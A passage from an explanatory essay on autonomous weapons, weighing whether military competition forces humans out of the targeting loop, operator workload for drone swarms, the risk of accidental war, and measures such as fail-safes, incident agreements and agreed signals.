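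Either way, this says little for full autonomy, since a drone with a distant operator has nobody aboard either.

### Whether competition forces people out

Arguments for removing the operator often start from the OODA loop, the American airman John Boyd's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd held that the side that completes this cycle faster has the advantage. If so, a country that requires human approval may lose to one that does not, and will drop the requirement once it realizes this. The Pentagon used similar reasoning in its April 2026 targeting doctrine, which forecasts that American forces may need completely autonomous systems. In RAND's game, Japan and the United States kept people in charge and escalated less, but China decided when the conflict would escalate.

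However, human approval slows only one part of the cycle. A ten-second approval adds about 1% to a drone's 15-minute flight to its target, but it would add a third to a 30-second fight between two aircraft. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers loitering munitions, intelligent decoys and even large swarms slow enough to keep people in the loop, and expects such systems to become the most common on the battlefield. It lists missile defence among the systems that need machine speed.

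The number of weapons may put more pressure on operators than the weapons' speed does. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones in the air, and each proposes a target every ten minutes. That makes 100 proposals a minute. If operators spend ten seconds on each, 17 of them can just keep up. If they spend two minutes, which allows for a real check, the army needs 200. Staffing those positions would be a serious burden, but an army that can supply 1,000 drones at a time could probably manage it. It will still be tempted to use only 17 operators and claim that the weapons are under human control.

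*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that human judgment in strategic decisions becomes more important as more armed forces depend on AI, because AI cannot reliably understand the situation in which it acts. The paper therefore rejects the idea that competition makes people dispensable. Its argument is more convincing for the decision to start a war than for the decision to attack one more tank in a battle.

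A government also has to consider the wars it might start by accident. Let q be the chance that a rival launches a surprise attack, A the harm that an automatic reply would then prevent, e the added chance that automatic weapons start a war by mistake, and C the cost of that war. Removing approval pays only if

q × A > e × C.

If A is a tenth of C and the chance of a surprise attack is 1%, the added chance of an accidental war must be below 0.1%. Few governments could be confident of that. Once a war has begun, the enemy is certain to attack and an accident can no longer start the war, although the war may still spread. Competitive pressure is therefore most likely to lead governments to take people out of the loop during a long war, and they have the least reason to do so in peacetime.

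Fear could still lead some countries to automate. Horowitz expects the temptation to be strongest for countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan. Countries that feel secure have less to gain. Most militaries also want to control their own weapons, which discourages automation but is often missing from arguments about competition.

### Ways to slow things down

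Since no regulator can halt a war, Scharre wants militaries to build in their own fail-safe measures. A drone could be limited to returning a set number of shots before it needs a person's permission to continue, somewhat like a circuit breaker. The limit could be very low in peacetime, when a drone that holds fire risks only itself, and higher in war.

Governments could also keep drones that can attack without human approval away from a rival's forces in peacetime, or fly them there unarmed. This removes the danger, and satellites or radar could at least detect whether the drones stay away. But the drones would be further from the enemy if a war began. If a government thinks it must have armed drones near a rival, it could require human approval for any attack and keep much of their deterrent value, because the drones could still report and follow an intruder.

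Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement to avoid incidents between the US and Soviet navies. Members would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over nuclear weapons. In the first minutes after an accident, officers would need a reason to believe a rival who tells them it was an accident, and neither of these commitments provides one. Sending the drone's recordings might help, if both sides had agreed beforehand on how to check them.

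Rivals could also agree on signals, such as a radio message that means "this aircraft will not fire first" or a turn away that both sides' software treats as backing down. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis, so programmers would have to write the agreed signals into the software. An enemy could then fake a retreat to get closer. The more a country reveals about how its weapons will react, the more easily a rival can avoid triggering them by accident, but the rival can also use that information to provoke an attack.
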